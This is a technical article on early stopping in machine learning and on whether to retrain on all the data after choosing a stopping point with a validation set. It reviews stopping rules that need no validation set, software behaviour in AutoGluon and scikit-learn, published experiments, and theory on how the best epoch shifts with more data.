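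Hölzl and colleagues tested the score on two image networks, using CIFAR-10, with clean and noisy labels, and the much larger ImageNet. The score matched or beat most of the alternatives, which included validation sets of 10% and 1%. On ImageNet, it added about 2.5 seconds to each epoch, while one pass over a 1% validation set took 16 seconds. Every model got the same number of training steps regardless of training set size, so the models with less data trained for more epochs. As in the earlier experiments, the models without a validation set benefited from extra training examples.

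Several other rules stop training when the network is changing little. In *Neural Velocity for hyperparameter tuning* (2025), Dalmasso, Bragagnolo and colleagues feed the network 100 images of random noise after each epoch and measure how much each neuron's outputs have changed since the previous epoch. They lower the learning rate when the average change levels off, and end training when it falls below a threshold. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) compares the topological structure of the network's connections from one epoch to the next, and stops training when the difference no longer shrinks. *Beyond Fixed Rounds* (2026) tracks how far the parameters have moved from their starting values. It is meant for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, so the central server has nothing to validate on.

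A network that has settled may already have overfitted, though. In the linear model, the weights change least at the very end of training, when they have fitted all the noise in the training data. Dalmasso and colleagues report that their rule stops near the start of overfitting on CIFAR-100, but the measurement cannot detect overfitting directly because noise images have no labels. The amount of change also depends on the learning rate, so a schedule that lowers the rate to zero will make any network settle.

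*GradES*, by Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), has a similar weakness. It stops training a transformer, the usual design for language models, one weight matrix at a time. When a matrix's gradient changes by less than a threshold from one step to the next, GradES freezes that matrix and keeps training the rest. On one 14-billion-parameter model, this cut training time by a third and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.81% compared with 90.80% for the full run and 90.71% for stopping on validation loss. Wen and colleagues observe that the gradients shrink as the cosine schedule lowers the learning rate, so the freezing times depend partly on the schedule. In most of their experiments, freezing could begin only halfway through the planned run, so changing the planned length also changes when freezing can start.

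A network's weights may also help show when to stop training. Sahu and colleagues measured how closely the first digits of the weights followed Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopping on this measure gave a mean test accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 58.0% for the best validation set. The extra training images could account for some or all of that difference. In a larger network that never clearly overfitted, the measure rose and fell periodically, and nobody has a good explanation for why it should track generalization.

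A recent rule for boosted trees shows why fresh data are hard to replace. Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, test whether each new tree still points in a direction that lowers the loss. For each of *n* validation examples, they multiply the tree's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction. Calling this product s_i, they compute

T = n · (average of s_i)²/(average of s_i²)

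If the current model is already the best possible, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The formula closely resembles that of Mahsereci and colleagues, whose rule Hines and Hines call the closest earlier proposal. But the test needs examples that weren't used to build the tree. The program has just fitted the tree to the gradients of the training data, so on that data even a tree that fits pure noise would appear to help. The method can improve the selection run, but it can't be used to decide when to stop retraining on all the data, because no unused examples remain.

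Stopping rules that avoid a validation set usually have their own settings, such as a threshold or a patience. Wen and colleagues had to tune their threshold by hand for different models and tasks. A practitioner could get such a threshold from a selection run by recording the signal's value at the best epoch, then end the retraining run when the signal reaches that value. This still assumes that a value from the smaller data set holds for the larger one.

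### Keeping a small holdout as a check

A compromise is to return most of the validation set to training and hold out a few examples. With 10,000 examples, the selection run might use 8,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The retraining run could then train on 9,500 and keep 500 of the old validation examples as a check. With a batch size of 100, twelve epochs would take 1,140 steps.

Such a small set can reveal only large problems. Suppose that on 10% of the examples, either the selected checkpoint or the retrained model is right, but not both. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. A drop of five points would stand out, and might come from a mistake in the learning-rate schedule or from labels that no longer match their examples after the merge. A gain of half a point would be too small to detect. The comparison also slightly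 favours the old checkpoint, because the 500 examples helped to select it.

The check works best if the practitioner fixes the run's length beforehand and looks at the score only once, at the end. Choosing the epoch with the best score on the 500 examples would turn them back into a validation set, one noisier than the set used in the selection run. The practitioner can also use a test set to detect a failed retraining run, but only once.

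### What software does

AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many models for tabular data, offers retraining as a single command. The documentation of AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.refit_full* distinguishes two cases. A model trained with a single validation set gets a new run on all the data, which takes about as long as the first and typically makes it slightly more accurate. If AutoGluon has instead trained a separate model for each cross-validation fold and averaged their predictions, the command replaces them with one model trained on everything. This typically lowers accuracy slightly but makes predictions 10 to 200 times faster. (The next section looks at whether retraining pays.)

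Refitted models have no validation scores. AutoGluon suggests scoring them on separate test data or, if there are none, using the original model's score as an estimate. It also warns that a refitted model not scored on separate data is untested and may not behave like the original. If users supply their own validation data and request refitting, the final model may train on those data too, according to comments in AutoGluon's source code, in which case they can't serve as a test set.

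AutoGluon's documentation for its refitting command doesn't describe how the number of epochs or trees is carried over. Some tools for boosted trees make this explicit. One wrapper for XGBoost, a boosting library, holds out 20% of the data by default, builds at most 500 trees, and stops after 25 trees without improvement. It then trains a new model on all the data, keeping the selected number of trees unchanged.

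In other programs, users have to carry the number over themselves and can easily pick the wrong one. The machine-learning library scikit-learn can stop training its linear models early, and it stores the number of iterations it ran in an attribute called n_iter_. That number includes the final iterations without improvement, so in the invented run from the first section it would be 10, although the best epoch was 7.

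If the user switches off early stopping for the retraining run, scikit-learn applies its stopping rule to the training loss instead, so the run may still end before the requested number of epochs. Wolfram's neural network software also monitors the training set, after issuing a warning, if given a stopping rule but no validation set. A rule based on the training data can detect when learning has stalled, but not when the model overfits.

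## Does retraining on all the data give a better model?

Retraining on the combined data usually gives a slightly better model. If the validation set was 20% of the data, returning it enlarges the training set by a quarter. In theory, when a model has many examples per parameter, the avoidable part of its loss is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so a quarter more data removes a fifth of that part. The measured error usually includes a part that no model can remove. If a classifier gets 10% of new examples wrong and the best possible one would get 7.5% wrong, retraining would lower its error to about 9.5%. Training for the wrong number of epochs could easily cancel that gain.

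### How often retraining helps

In *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation*, Ram, Gray and colleagues (2023) tuned LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting library, on 40 two-class data sets. They held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, chose settings by random search, and then retrained with those settings on all the data. On test data, the retrained model beat the original in 260 of 400 cases (65%) and did worse in 89 (22.25%). They report no significant difference in the remaining 51 (12.75%), but apparently did not use a statistical test to decide this, since their detailed tables count two scores as equal only if they differ by less than one part in 100,000.

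The source of the 400 cases is unclear. Forty data sets, three validation shares and two measures of success make 240 cases. The detailed tables give percentages in steps of five for groups of ten data sets, which suggests two runs per data set and therefore 480 cases. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because averaging the tables gives almost the same split, with 66% better, 21.5% worse and 12.5% equal.

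The retrained model did worse in 22.25% of cases, but this may overstate how often retraining does real harm. When two models are almost equally good, one will score higher on a finite test set by luck. If retraining made no real difference, the retrained model would do better in about half of the cases that were not ties. It did better in three quarters of them, so retraining has a real benefit on average, but chance probably decided many of the individual results.

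The next table shows the average relative change from retraining, in percent. It combines how often retraining helped or hurt with the average gain and loss, counting ties as zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Examples | Balanced accuracy, 10% held out | 20% | 30% | AUC, 10% held out | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,000 | +0.54 | +0.82 | +0.99 | +0.52 | −0.22 | +0.18 |
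| 5,000–10,000 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.50 | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| 10,000–50,000 | +0.07 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| 50,000–100,000 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 |

Retraining generally helped more when it added more held-out data back to the training set. It also improved balanced accuracy more on small data sets. The average change was negative in only one group, where retraining improved results by an average of 0.42% in 75% of cases but worsened them by an average of 2.15% in the other 25%. The group had only ten data sets, so one or two bad runs could explain the negative average.

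The search behind these results covered ten LightGBM settings, and only one of them, the number of trees, corresponds to the stopping point. So it is unclear whether the number of trees was the reason when retraining hurt.

### What retraining can and cannot recover

Ram and colleagues separate two costs of using a validation set. Write R(s, n) for the expected loss on new data of a model trained on *n* examples with setting *s*. The search uses *m* of the *n* examples for training and picks the setting ŝ, although s* would have been best. The costs are

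mis-specification risk = R(ŝ, m) − R(s*, m)

hold-in risk = R(ŝ, m) − R(ŝ, n)

The mis-specification risk is the extra loss from a wrong setting, and the hold-in risk is the extra loss from training on less data. Suppose the chosen setting gives a loss of 0.50 on 8,000 examples and 0.47 on 10,000, while the best setting would have given 0.48 on 8,000. The wrong setting then adds 0.02 to the loss, and the missing data add 0.03. Retraining on all 10,000 examples removes the 0.03 but keeps the wrong setting. Retraining makes the model worse if the hold-in risk is negative, which can happen, for instance, when the chosen setting suits 8,000 examples but not 10,000.

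A large validation set leaves less data for training, but retraining on all the data makes up for this. When Lorraine and colleagues tuned a single penalty, however, test accuracy was similar with and without retraining.

In the LightGBM experiments, the search missed the best setting in 50% to 95% of cases, depending on the group. On the smallest data sets, missing it made results 0.9% to 2% worse on average, about as much as retraining typically improved them there. On larger ones, results were at most 0.7% worse. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because Ram and colleagues identified the best setting by its test score, which partly reflects luck.

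### A rule for deciding whether to retrain

Ram and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between the original model and the retrained one:

1. Retrain on all *n* examples with the chosen setting.
2. Compute the average loss of both models on those same *n* examples.
3. Subtract the retrained model's loss from the original's, and call the result *I*.
4. Use the retrained model if I > 2B · √(2 · log(2(L + 2)/δ)/n). Otherwise keep the original.

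*B* is the largest possible loss on one example, *L* is the number of settings tried, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee behind the rule fails. The threshold comes from a bound on how much an average over *n* examples can differ from the true expected loss.

Such bounds allow for the worst case, so the threshold can be very high. If the loss is the error rate, so that *B* is 1, then with 36 settings, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the retrained model would have to lower the error on the combined data by 7.7 percentage points. If 2,000 of the examples were in the validation set and the error on the other 8,000 stayed the same, the validation error would have to fall by 38 points. The rule would almost always keep the original model in this case, even though retraining usually helps. With a million examples, the threshold is 0.77 points.

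Another weakness of the rule for early stopping is that overfitting makes it favour the retrained model even more. *I* is computed only on examples that model was trained on, so overfitting makes *I* larger. The full theory includes a term for the model's flexibility, but the rule omits it because it is assumed to be small compared with the other errors.

Ram and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data with small neural networks and between 512 and 16,384 examples. It often chose the better model, but not always. The more useful finding is that retraining usually helped when they trained the final model at least as close to the minimum of its training loss as the models in the search. When they stopped further from the minimum, the original model was sometimes clearly better. The labels contained no errors, which favours long training, so the experiments are better evidence of the danger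 of stopping retraining too early than of the danger of overfitting.

### A direct test of carrying the epoch over

The most direct test of retraining with a carried-over stopping point is in an appendix to a paper by Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), *Better by Default*. They used LightGBM and their own neural network for tabular data, RealMLP. They split the data available for training and validation into five folds and trained five models, each with a different fold held out. If V_i(t) is the validation loss of model *i* after *t* epochs or trees, there are two ways to choose the stopping point:

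- Individual stopping chooses the *t* with the lowest V_i(t), so each model has its own.
- Joint stopping chooses the *t* with the lowest sum V_1(t) + … + V_5(t), so all five models share one.

They then trained new models on all five folds, each from a different random start, and stopped them at the chosen points. RealMLP always trains for 256 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and falls in four cycles, and then restores the weights from the chosen epoch. Retraining therefore kept the same number of epochs and stretched the learning-rate schedule to fit the larger data set. By the chosen epoch, the retrained network had taken about 25% more steps than the original. LightGBM built up to 1,000 trees, with a patience of 300.

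The three researchers ran the experiment on 118 data sets that they had used to tune the default settings of both methods, and on 90 new ones. They averaged the errors across data sets with a geometric mean, after adding 0.01 to each error to keep near-perfect scores from dominating. The table shows the percentage reduction in classification error relative to one model trained on four folds with individual stopping, along with how many training runs each method needs and how many models it uses for predictions.

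| Method | Runs | Models used | RealMLP, tuning data sets | RealMLP, new data sets | LightGBM, tuning data sets | LightGBM, new data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrained model, individual stopping | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| One retrained model, joint stopping | 6 | 1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Five fold models, individual stopping | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Five fold models, joint stopping | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
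| Five retrained models, individual stopping | 10 | 5 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Five retrained models, joint stopping | 10 | 5 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Retraining a single model lowered the average error in every case. For LightGBM on the new data sets, the gain with individual stopping was uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.9% to 3.6%), while with joint stopping the interval was 4.1% to 4.6%. The difference may be due to a few data sets on which one fold gave a poor number of trees.

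With joint stopping, the gain from retraining RealMLP was 5.3% instead of 2.8% on the tuning data sets and 4.7% instead of 3.2% on the new ones. Summing the curves averages out some of the noise in each fold. Without retraining, joint stopping lowered the error of a single RealMLP model by only 1.6% and 0.7% respectively, and it made a single LightGBM model slightly worse. A model with its own validation fold can return to a checkpoint that happened to be good in that particular run. This luck does not carry over to a retraining run, which starts from different random numbers, so retraining probably needs a stopping point that works well across runs.

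The pattern for RealMLP was much the same on regression. Retraining one model gave gains of 2.8% and 1.3% under individual stopping, and 4.5% and 2.6% under joint stopping. For LightGBM, the choice made almost no difference, with all gains between 3.7% and 4.1%.

The experiment shows that carrying over the number of epochs works well on average across many data sets. It doesn't show that this number is best, because the researchers didn't try retraining for fewer or more epochs, or matching the number of steps instead. They also used fixed default settings throughout and note that tuning the settings for each data set might change the comparison.

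### When more data did not help

An older experiment with image networks gave mixed results. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, first used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. He then added the validation images to the training set and trained again. Some of these runs lasted for the average number of epochs that the first runs had taken, and others continued until the training loss stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, adding the validation images increased the training set from 45,000 to 50,000 images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

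| Data set | Stopped on validation accuracy | All data, same number of epochs | All data, stopped on training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asirra (cats and dogs) | 93.09 | 96.01 | 96.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 88.88 | 91.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.03 | 69.08 | 71.01 |
| HASYv2 (handwritten symbols) | 85.92 | 85.05 | 82.89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.67 | 99.57 | 99.64 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 78.66 | 78.64 | 83.25 |

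Most of these scores come from averaging the predictions of ten networks. In the last column, the Asirra score comes from only one network and the HASYv2 score from only three, because the runs took so long. Having fewer networks to average may partly explain the low HASYv2 score.

With the number of epochs fixed, the extra data clearly improved performance on two data sets and slightly reduced it on the other four. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by one percentage point, more than chance variation in a 10,000-image test set would usually explain. A fixed-length run may end at an epoch where performance has temporarily dipped, while a run with validation data can avoid stopping there.

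Stopping on the training loss brought large gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, but those networks also trained for much longer. On CIFAR-100, they took 696 epochs on average, compared with 155 for the networks with a validation set. To separate the effect of the extra images from that of longer training, Thoma would also have had to train on the original 45,000 images for 696 epochs. Stopping on validation accuracy may have ended the first runs too early, as it did in the experiments of Apicella and colleagues. If so, retraining on all the data for the same number of epochs would also stop too early.

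These networks had other protection against overfitting, including a penalty on large weights and dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. The results therefore do not show that training loss is a safe signal for when to stop.

### Keeping the fold models instead

A cross-validation ensemble uses all the data without retraining. It keeps the model from each fold and averages their predictions. Each model stops at its own best epoch, and each example is in the training set of all but one model.

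For squared error, an exact identity shows why averaging helps. If the predictions for one example are f_1 to f_k, their average is f̄ and the truth is *y*, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

Suppose two models predict 8 and 12 and the truth is 9. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Each prediction is 2 away from their mean of 10, so the second term, the average squared distance from that mean, is 4. The squared error of the averaged prediction is therefore 5 − 4 = 1. This error is never larger than the models' average squared error, and the difference grows as their predictions move further apart.

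Retraining reduces the first term by improving each model, while averaging subtracts the second. The two gains can therefore add up, which fits the table above, where averaging five retrained models did best in nearly every column. Averaging helped RealMLP more than LightGBM, perhaps because networks with different random starting weights disagree more than sets of boosted trees do.

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular data sets that uses cross-validation ensembles for every method with a conventional training run. After setting aside the test data, it divides the rest into eight folds and trains eight models, each on seven folds, using the remaining fold for early stopping if the method supports it. It then averages the eight models' predictions. For data sets with fewer than 500 training examples, it repeats five-fold cross-validation five times, which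 gives 25 models. This did consistently better on test data than eight folds, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more reliable tuning and how much from the larger ensemble.

The paper gives two main reasons for not retraining. First, the fold models together have already trained on all the data. Second, a retrained model would have to take its number of epochs or trees from the earlier runs. Retraining also adds less data with eight folds than with five, since a model trained on seven of eight folds gains 14% more examples, compared with 25% for one trained on four of five.

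*Beyond IID* also criticizes earlier evidence for retraining from Zabërgja and colleagues, who compared retrained models with a single model trained on a fixed 70% of the data and tuned on the other 30%. According to *Beyond IID*, this comparison changes the amount of training data and the validation method at the same time, and it leaves out ensembles. It is therefore weak evidence on whether to retrain or keep the fold models.

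On whether retraining gives a better model, *Beyond IID* cites an experiment by Holzmüller and colleagues in which five cross-validation models beat one retrained model for RealMLP but not consistently for LightGBM. The two papers share an author, so this is not an independent assessment. *Beyond IID* describes how best to combine early stopping, tuning and retraining as an open and underexplored question.

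### Accuracy against running cost

Retraining adds little to the total training time after extensive tuning. BeyondArena tries 25 settings per method, so with eight folds, tuning takes 200 training runs, and one retraining run adds half a percent. Without tuning, the difference is larger, because joint stopping followed by retraining takes six runs, while the cross-validation ensemble takes five.

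An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing and memory to make predictions as a single model, for as long as it is in use. For LightGBM, there is little reason to use an ensemble, because a single model retrained with joint stopping had lower classification error than the five fold models and about the same error in regression on the new data sets. The ensemble was clearly better only in regression on the tuning data sets, by 5.3% to 3.7%.

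For RealMLP, the ensemble was more accurate on all four groups of data sets. On the new classification data sets, it reduced the error by 7.7%, compared with 4.7% for the single retrained model. If the original error is 10%, the ensemble makes about three fewer mistakes per 1,000 predictions than the retrained model. That could justify the extra computation for a medical diagnosis made once a day, but perhaps not for a program that ranks millions of advertisements. *Beyond IID* found that tuned RealMLP ensembles were even slower at prediction than large pretrained models for tables.

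Retraining also leaves the final model without a validation score. In a cross-validation ensemble, every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. These predictions give an estimate of accuracy, which is often a little too low for the ensemble because each prediction comes from only one model. They can also help correct overconfident probabilities or set each model's weight. A retrained model has no such predictions, and scoring it on a separate test set means holding out some of the data that retraining was meant to use.

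### What newer benchmarks do

The main tests of retraining date from 2023 and 2024, and the results of Thoma and of Lorraine and colleagues are older. The 2026 benchmarks cover newer models and more data sets, but they use a policy fixed in advance instead of comparing retraining with the alternatives.

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on 94 biomedical data sets. It usually splits data sets with more than 500 examples into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Methods that stop early, including boosted trees and neural networks, train on only the 70%, even for the final test. Linear models and random forests, which need no validation data during training, use the training and validation sets combined, or 85% of the data.

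Several pretrained models also use the 85%. They predict from labelled examples supplied as input, without further training, so they have no stopping point to choose. The 85% gives them 21% more examples than the methods that stop early. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found pretrained models the strongest group overall, and some of that lead may come from the extra data. Retraining the boosted trees and neural networks on the same 85%, or using cross-validation ensembles for them as BeyondArena does, would make the comparison fairer.

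## Does the best epoch move when more data of the same kind are added?

The best stopping point usually moves when the training set grows. It tends to come after more steps, while the number of epochs can rise or fall but more often falls. Returning a 20% validation set to the training data enlarges the training set by 25%, and the resulting shift is usually small and has little effect on the error.

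### A worked case

In the linear model, the best time to stop along one direction is t* = log(1 + *x*)/λ, as derived in the section on why stopping early limits overfitting. Time is the learning rate times the number of steps, and λ is the curvature. The quantity *x* measures how much can be learned about the weight, and it grows in proportion to the sample size.

Suppose λ is 1 and *x* is 4 in the selection run. With 25% more data, *x* becomes 5 and t* rises from log 5 to log 6, or from 1.61 to 1.79, so training should last 11% longer. The table applies this calculation to the earlier example, where the best epoch was the twelfth with 8,000 examples in batches of 100. The error shown is the avoidable error relative to the signal.

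| Run | Steps | Epochs | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection run | 960 | 12 | 1.61 | 0.200 |
| Retraining for the same number of steps | 960 | 9.6 | 1.61 | 0.168 |
| Retraining for the same number of epochs | 1,200 | 12 | 2.01 | 0.168 |
| Retraining for the best length | 1,069 | 10.7 | 1.79 | 0.167 |

With the added data, training for the same number of steps stops too early, and training for the same number of epochs stops too late, since the best epoch now comes 11% earlier. But either rule raises the error by less than 1% compared with stopping at the best epoch, while the added data lower the error by 16%.

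The cost is small because the error curve is flat near its minimum. If *a* is the share of the gap still open when training stops, and a* = 1/(1 + x) is the best share, the error formula becomes

error = 1/(1 + x) + (1 + 1/x) · (a − a*)²

The extra error grows with the square of the miss, so a small miss costs very little.

This is a simplified model, and it assumes the following:

- Only one direction matters.
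- Each step uses the gradient over the whole training set. Counting 80 or 100 steps per epoch treats small batches as if they followed the same path.
- The learning rate is small and constant.
- The curvature stays the same as the data grow.
- The selection run found the truly best time for its 8,000 examples.

### Weak and strong signals

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *x*, again with 25% more data. The last two columns show how far the error ends up above its new minimum.

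| *x* in the selection run | Change in best number of steps | Change in best number of epochs | Extra error, same steps | Extra error, same epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +24% | −1% | 0.41% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | +17% | −6% | 1.25% | 0.23% |
| 4 | +11% | −11% | 0.80% | 0.78% |
| 10 | +9% | −13% | 0.41% | 0.85% |
| 100 | +5% | −16% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

When the signal is weak, log(1 + *x*) is close to *x*, so the best stopping time grows in proportion to the data and the best number of epochs stays the same. When the signal is strong, the logarithm is already large and 25% more data adds only about 0.22 to it, so the best number of steps barely changes.

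Few practitioners know *x*, but not knowing it adds little error. Training for the same number of steps adds at most 1.25%, and training for the same number of epochs adds at most about 0.9%. Stopping halfway between the two, at 1,080 steps in the example, keeps the extra error below 0.2% for any *x*.

A learning rate that shrinks during training changes these step counts. Sonthalia and colleagues derive exact formulas for several schedules. If the rate at step *k* is proportional to 1/k, the share of the gap still open shrinks only as a power of *k*, not exponentially. Suppose the best stopping point under this schedule was step 960. Training for 11% longer, measured by the sum of the learning rates, would take about 2,230 steps in total. Training to step 1,200 would add only 3%, so both rules would stop too soon.

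### When examples do not far outnumber parameters

The assumption of fixed curvature fails when a model has more parameters than examples. Suppose there are *d* parameters and the input distribution varies equally in all *d* directions. A sample of *n* examples, with *n* well below *d*, varies along only *n* directions, each with a curvature λ of about d/n. More examples add new directions and lower the curvature of the existing ones. The product nλ stays the same, so *x* does too, and t* grows in proportion to *n*. The best number of epochs therefore doesn't change, however strong the signal is.

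Shen and colleagues prove bounds that agree with this. When there are far fewer examples (*n*) than parameters (*d*), the best stopping time is roughly proportional to *n*/*d*. When there are far more, it grows like log(*n*/*d*), so the same number of steps stays nearly right as data are added. They also analyse a model that is given only a few of the many features that affect the labels. If examples and parameters are both few compared with the total number of features, the best stopping time is again proportional to *n*, because the unseen features act as extra noise and weaken the signal.

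These bounds are loose when *n* is close to *d*, where the curvatures in the sample range down to zero. The error formula of Advani and colleagues averages over that range. Solving it numerically for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 gives the following shifts for 25% more data.

| Examples per parameter | Change in best number of epochs | Change in best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | +6% | +33% |
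| 0.8 to 1.0 | +2% | +27% |
| 2 to 2.5 | −16% | +5% |
| 4 to 5 | −19% | +1% |

Up to one example per parameter, adding data moves the best epoch only slightly later. From about two examples per parameter, it is better to keep the number of steps fixed rather than the number of epochs. As data accumulate, the smallest curvatures in the sample rise towards their true value, so the model learns its slowest directions in fewer steps, which offsets the need to train for longer.

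Using the wrong rule does little harm here too. Increasing the data from 0.8 to 1.0 examples per parameter removes about 20% of the avoidable error, and keeping the number of steps fixed instead of the number of epochs adds back about 1%.

Both theories assume random inputs with equal variance in every direction. Sonthalia and colleagues note that the simple stopping-time estimate of Advani and colleagues works only when the curvatures are similar in size. In real data, curvatures often differ by orders of magnitude.

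### Problems that need more epochs as data grow

When curvatures are unequal, the best stopping time can depend mainly on the slow directions. In the earlier house-price example, it depended almost entirely on roominess. With 125 houses instead of 100, the best common stopping time rises by 24%, from about 9.5 to 11.8. This is close to the 25% increase in data, so the same number of epochs is nearly right. If house size were the only input, the best time would rise by only 9%.

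A rough calculation extends this to many directions, where the *m*-th direction has curvature m⁻ᵇ and true weight mᶜ. The exponent *b* sets how fast the curvatures fall as *m* increases, and *c* sets whether the weights grow or shrink.

1. By time *t*, training has learned roughly the directions with λt above 1. These are the first *M*, where M = t^(1/b).
2. Each learned direction adds about σ²/n of noise to the squared prediction error, so the noise is proportional to M/n.
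3. The unlearned directions leave an error proportional to M^(1 − b + 2c), provided b − 2c is greater than 1.
4. The best time balances the two, which happens when M^(b − 2c) is proportional to *n*.

The best number of steps therefore grows as

n^(b/(b − 2c))

If all the true weights are equally large, *c* is zero and the exponent is 1, so the best number of epochs stays the same as data are added. This agrees with the earlier comparison with ridge regression, where the best penalty is proportional to 1/*n* and the matching training time is therefore proportional to *n*. If the weights shrink along the directions that are learned more slowly, the best number of epochs falls as data are added. It rises if they grow, because more data make it worthwhile to learn slower directions, which then carry more signal.

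Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, proved a result with the same exponent for training on one random example at a time. Earlier theory had suggested that one pass through the data was enough, although practitioners regularly made several. They confirmed that one pass is enough on "easy" problems if the learning rate is suitable. On "hard" problems, where too much of the signal lies in slow directions, the best number of passes grows with the sample size. Fitting a sudden jump with smooth curves is a typical hard problem. They credited Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) with an earlier analysis of early stopping for full-batch gradient descent, a method that reaches the best possible rate on easy problems.

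They tested the theory on four artificial problems with 100 to 1,000 examples, averaging over 100 repetitions. In the two easy problems, the best number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples, n, so the best number of epochs stayed the same. In the two hard ones, the best number of steps grew almost exactly as predicted, in proportion to n^1.25 and n^1.5, so ten times as many examples required about 1.8 and 3.2 times as many epochs. The order in which training drew the examples did not affect this growth.

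The increase is much smaller for retraining. With 25% more data, the best number of epochs in the hardest of these problems rises by 12%. If the error followed the two terms of the rough calculation exactly, keeping the same number of epochs would leave it less than 0.1% above its minimum, and keeping the same number of steps would leave it about 0.6% above.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the MNIST handwritten digits and found that the best number of passes grew with the sample size. Their estimates of how MNIST's curvatures and signal fall off put it barely on the hard side. By their formula, the best number of passes would rise by about 13% with ten times as much data. They caution that the theory gives only bounds on this number, and a slightly different estimate would have put MNIST on the easy side.

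### Measurements on neural networks

Shen and colleagues measured the best stopping time on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after giving 20% of the examples wrong labels. The best time rose with the number of examples on all three datasets. However, they measured time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which would rise even if the best epoch stayed constant or fell more slowly than the data grew. The result shows that larger training sets need more steps, but not whether they need more or fewer epochs.

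Stollenwerk (2022), in *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, reports the number of epochs directly. He trained existing language models further to mark the names of people, places and other things in text. The study covers five combinations of model and data set in English, Swedish and Spanish, using between 0.5% and 100% of the training and validation data, with five runs for each size.

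The learning rate rises for two epochs and then stays constant until the validation loss goes up. Training then continues for seven more epochs while the rate falls to zero. If the loss reaches a new low during those epochs, the constant rate resumes. A run therefore ends eight epochs after its lowest validation loss. The table shows average results for a large English model, with the eight epochs subtracted in the third column.

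| Share of the data | Epochs trained | Epoch with the lowest validation loss | Steps to that epoch (all data = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.4 | 41.4 | 6 |
| 1% | 35.2 | 27.2 | 9 |
| 2% | 22.6 | 14.6 | 9 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 9.6 | 15 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 7.4 | 23 |
| 20% | 13.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 3.2 | 40 |
| 80% | 11.4 | 3.4 | 85 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 3.2 | 100 |

As the data grew 200-fold, the best epoch fell by a factor of 13 and the number of steps to reach it rose by a factor of about 15. Over the whole range, the best number of steps grew roughly with the square root of the data, midway between the two rules. The smaller validation sets do not explain the fall in the best epoch, because when Stollenwerk kept the validation set at full size for a smaller English model, the number of epochs trained still fell from 41.6 to 11.0.

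Neither rule fits the whole range. The number of steps stayed almost the same between 1% and 2% of the data, while the number of epochs stayed almost the same above 40%. This levelling off in epochs may come partly from the procedure, since the learning rate is still rising during the first two epochs and the best epoch is therefore unlikely to come before the third.

Going from 80% to 100% of the data is a 25% increase, the same as adding a 20% validation set back to the training data. Across the five combinations, the average best epoch fell by 10%, from 4.1 to 3.7. That is close to the 11% in the worked case, but the agreement is partly luck. The best epoch fell in four combinations and rose in one, and the average change is only about two and a half times its standard error.

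Stollenwerk concludes that the best number of epochs "only decreases" as data are added. The overall trend is downward, but there are a few small reversals. In one Swedish data set, the average number of epochs trained rose from 35.6 to 42.0 when the share of the data used rose from 1.5% to 2%.

Stollenwerk then retrained three of the models on the combined training and validation data for the number of epochs found before. Adding the validation sets enlarged the training data by about 12% to 42%. The average F1 score on the test set did not fall in any of the 29 cases with usable results. It rose by 0% to 1.1% with the full data sets, and by 8%, 16% and 59% with the smallest usable subsets.

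The largest of these gains probably came partly from longer training. Training for the same number of epochs on 42% more data takes 42% more steps, and a model trained on so few sentences may have needed them. Stollenwerk did not retrain for the original number of steps, which would have separated the effect of more data from that of longer training.

Stopping too soon did far more harm than training too long in these experiments. With 2% of the English data, the large model scored 0.34 after a fixed five epochs and 0.83 after twenty. With all the data, it scored 0.918 and 0.920, even though the validation loss of a similar model was lowest after about three epochs. Keeping the same number of epochs when data are added is therefore the safer rule for this kind of training, though a network that overfits badly would need more caution.

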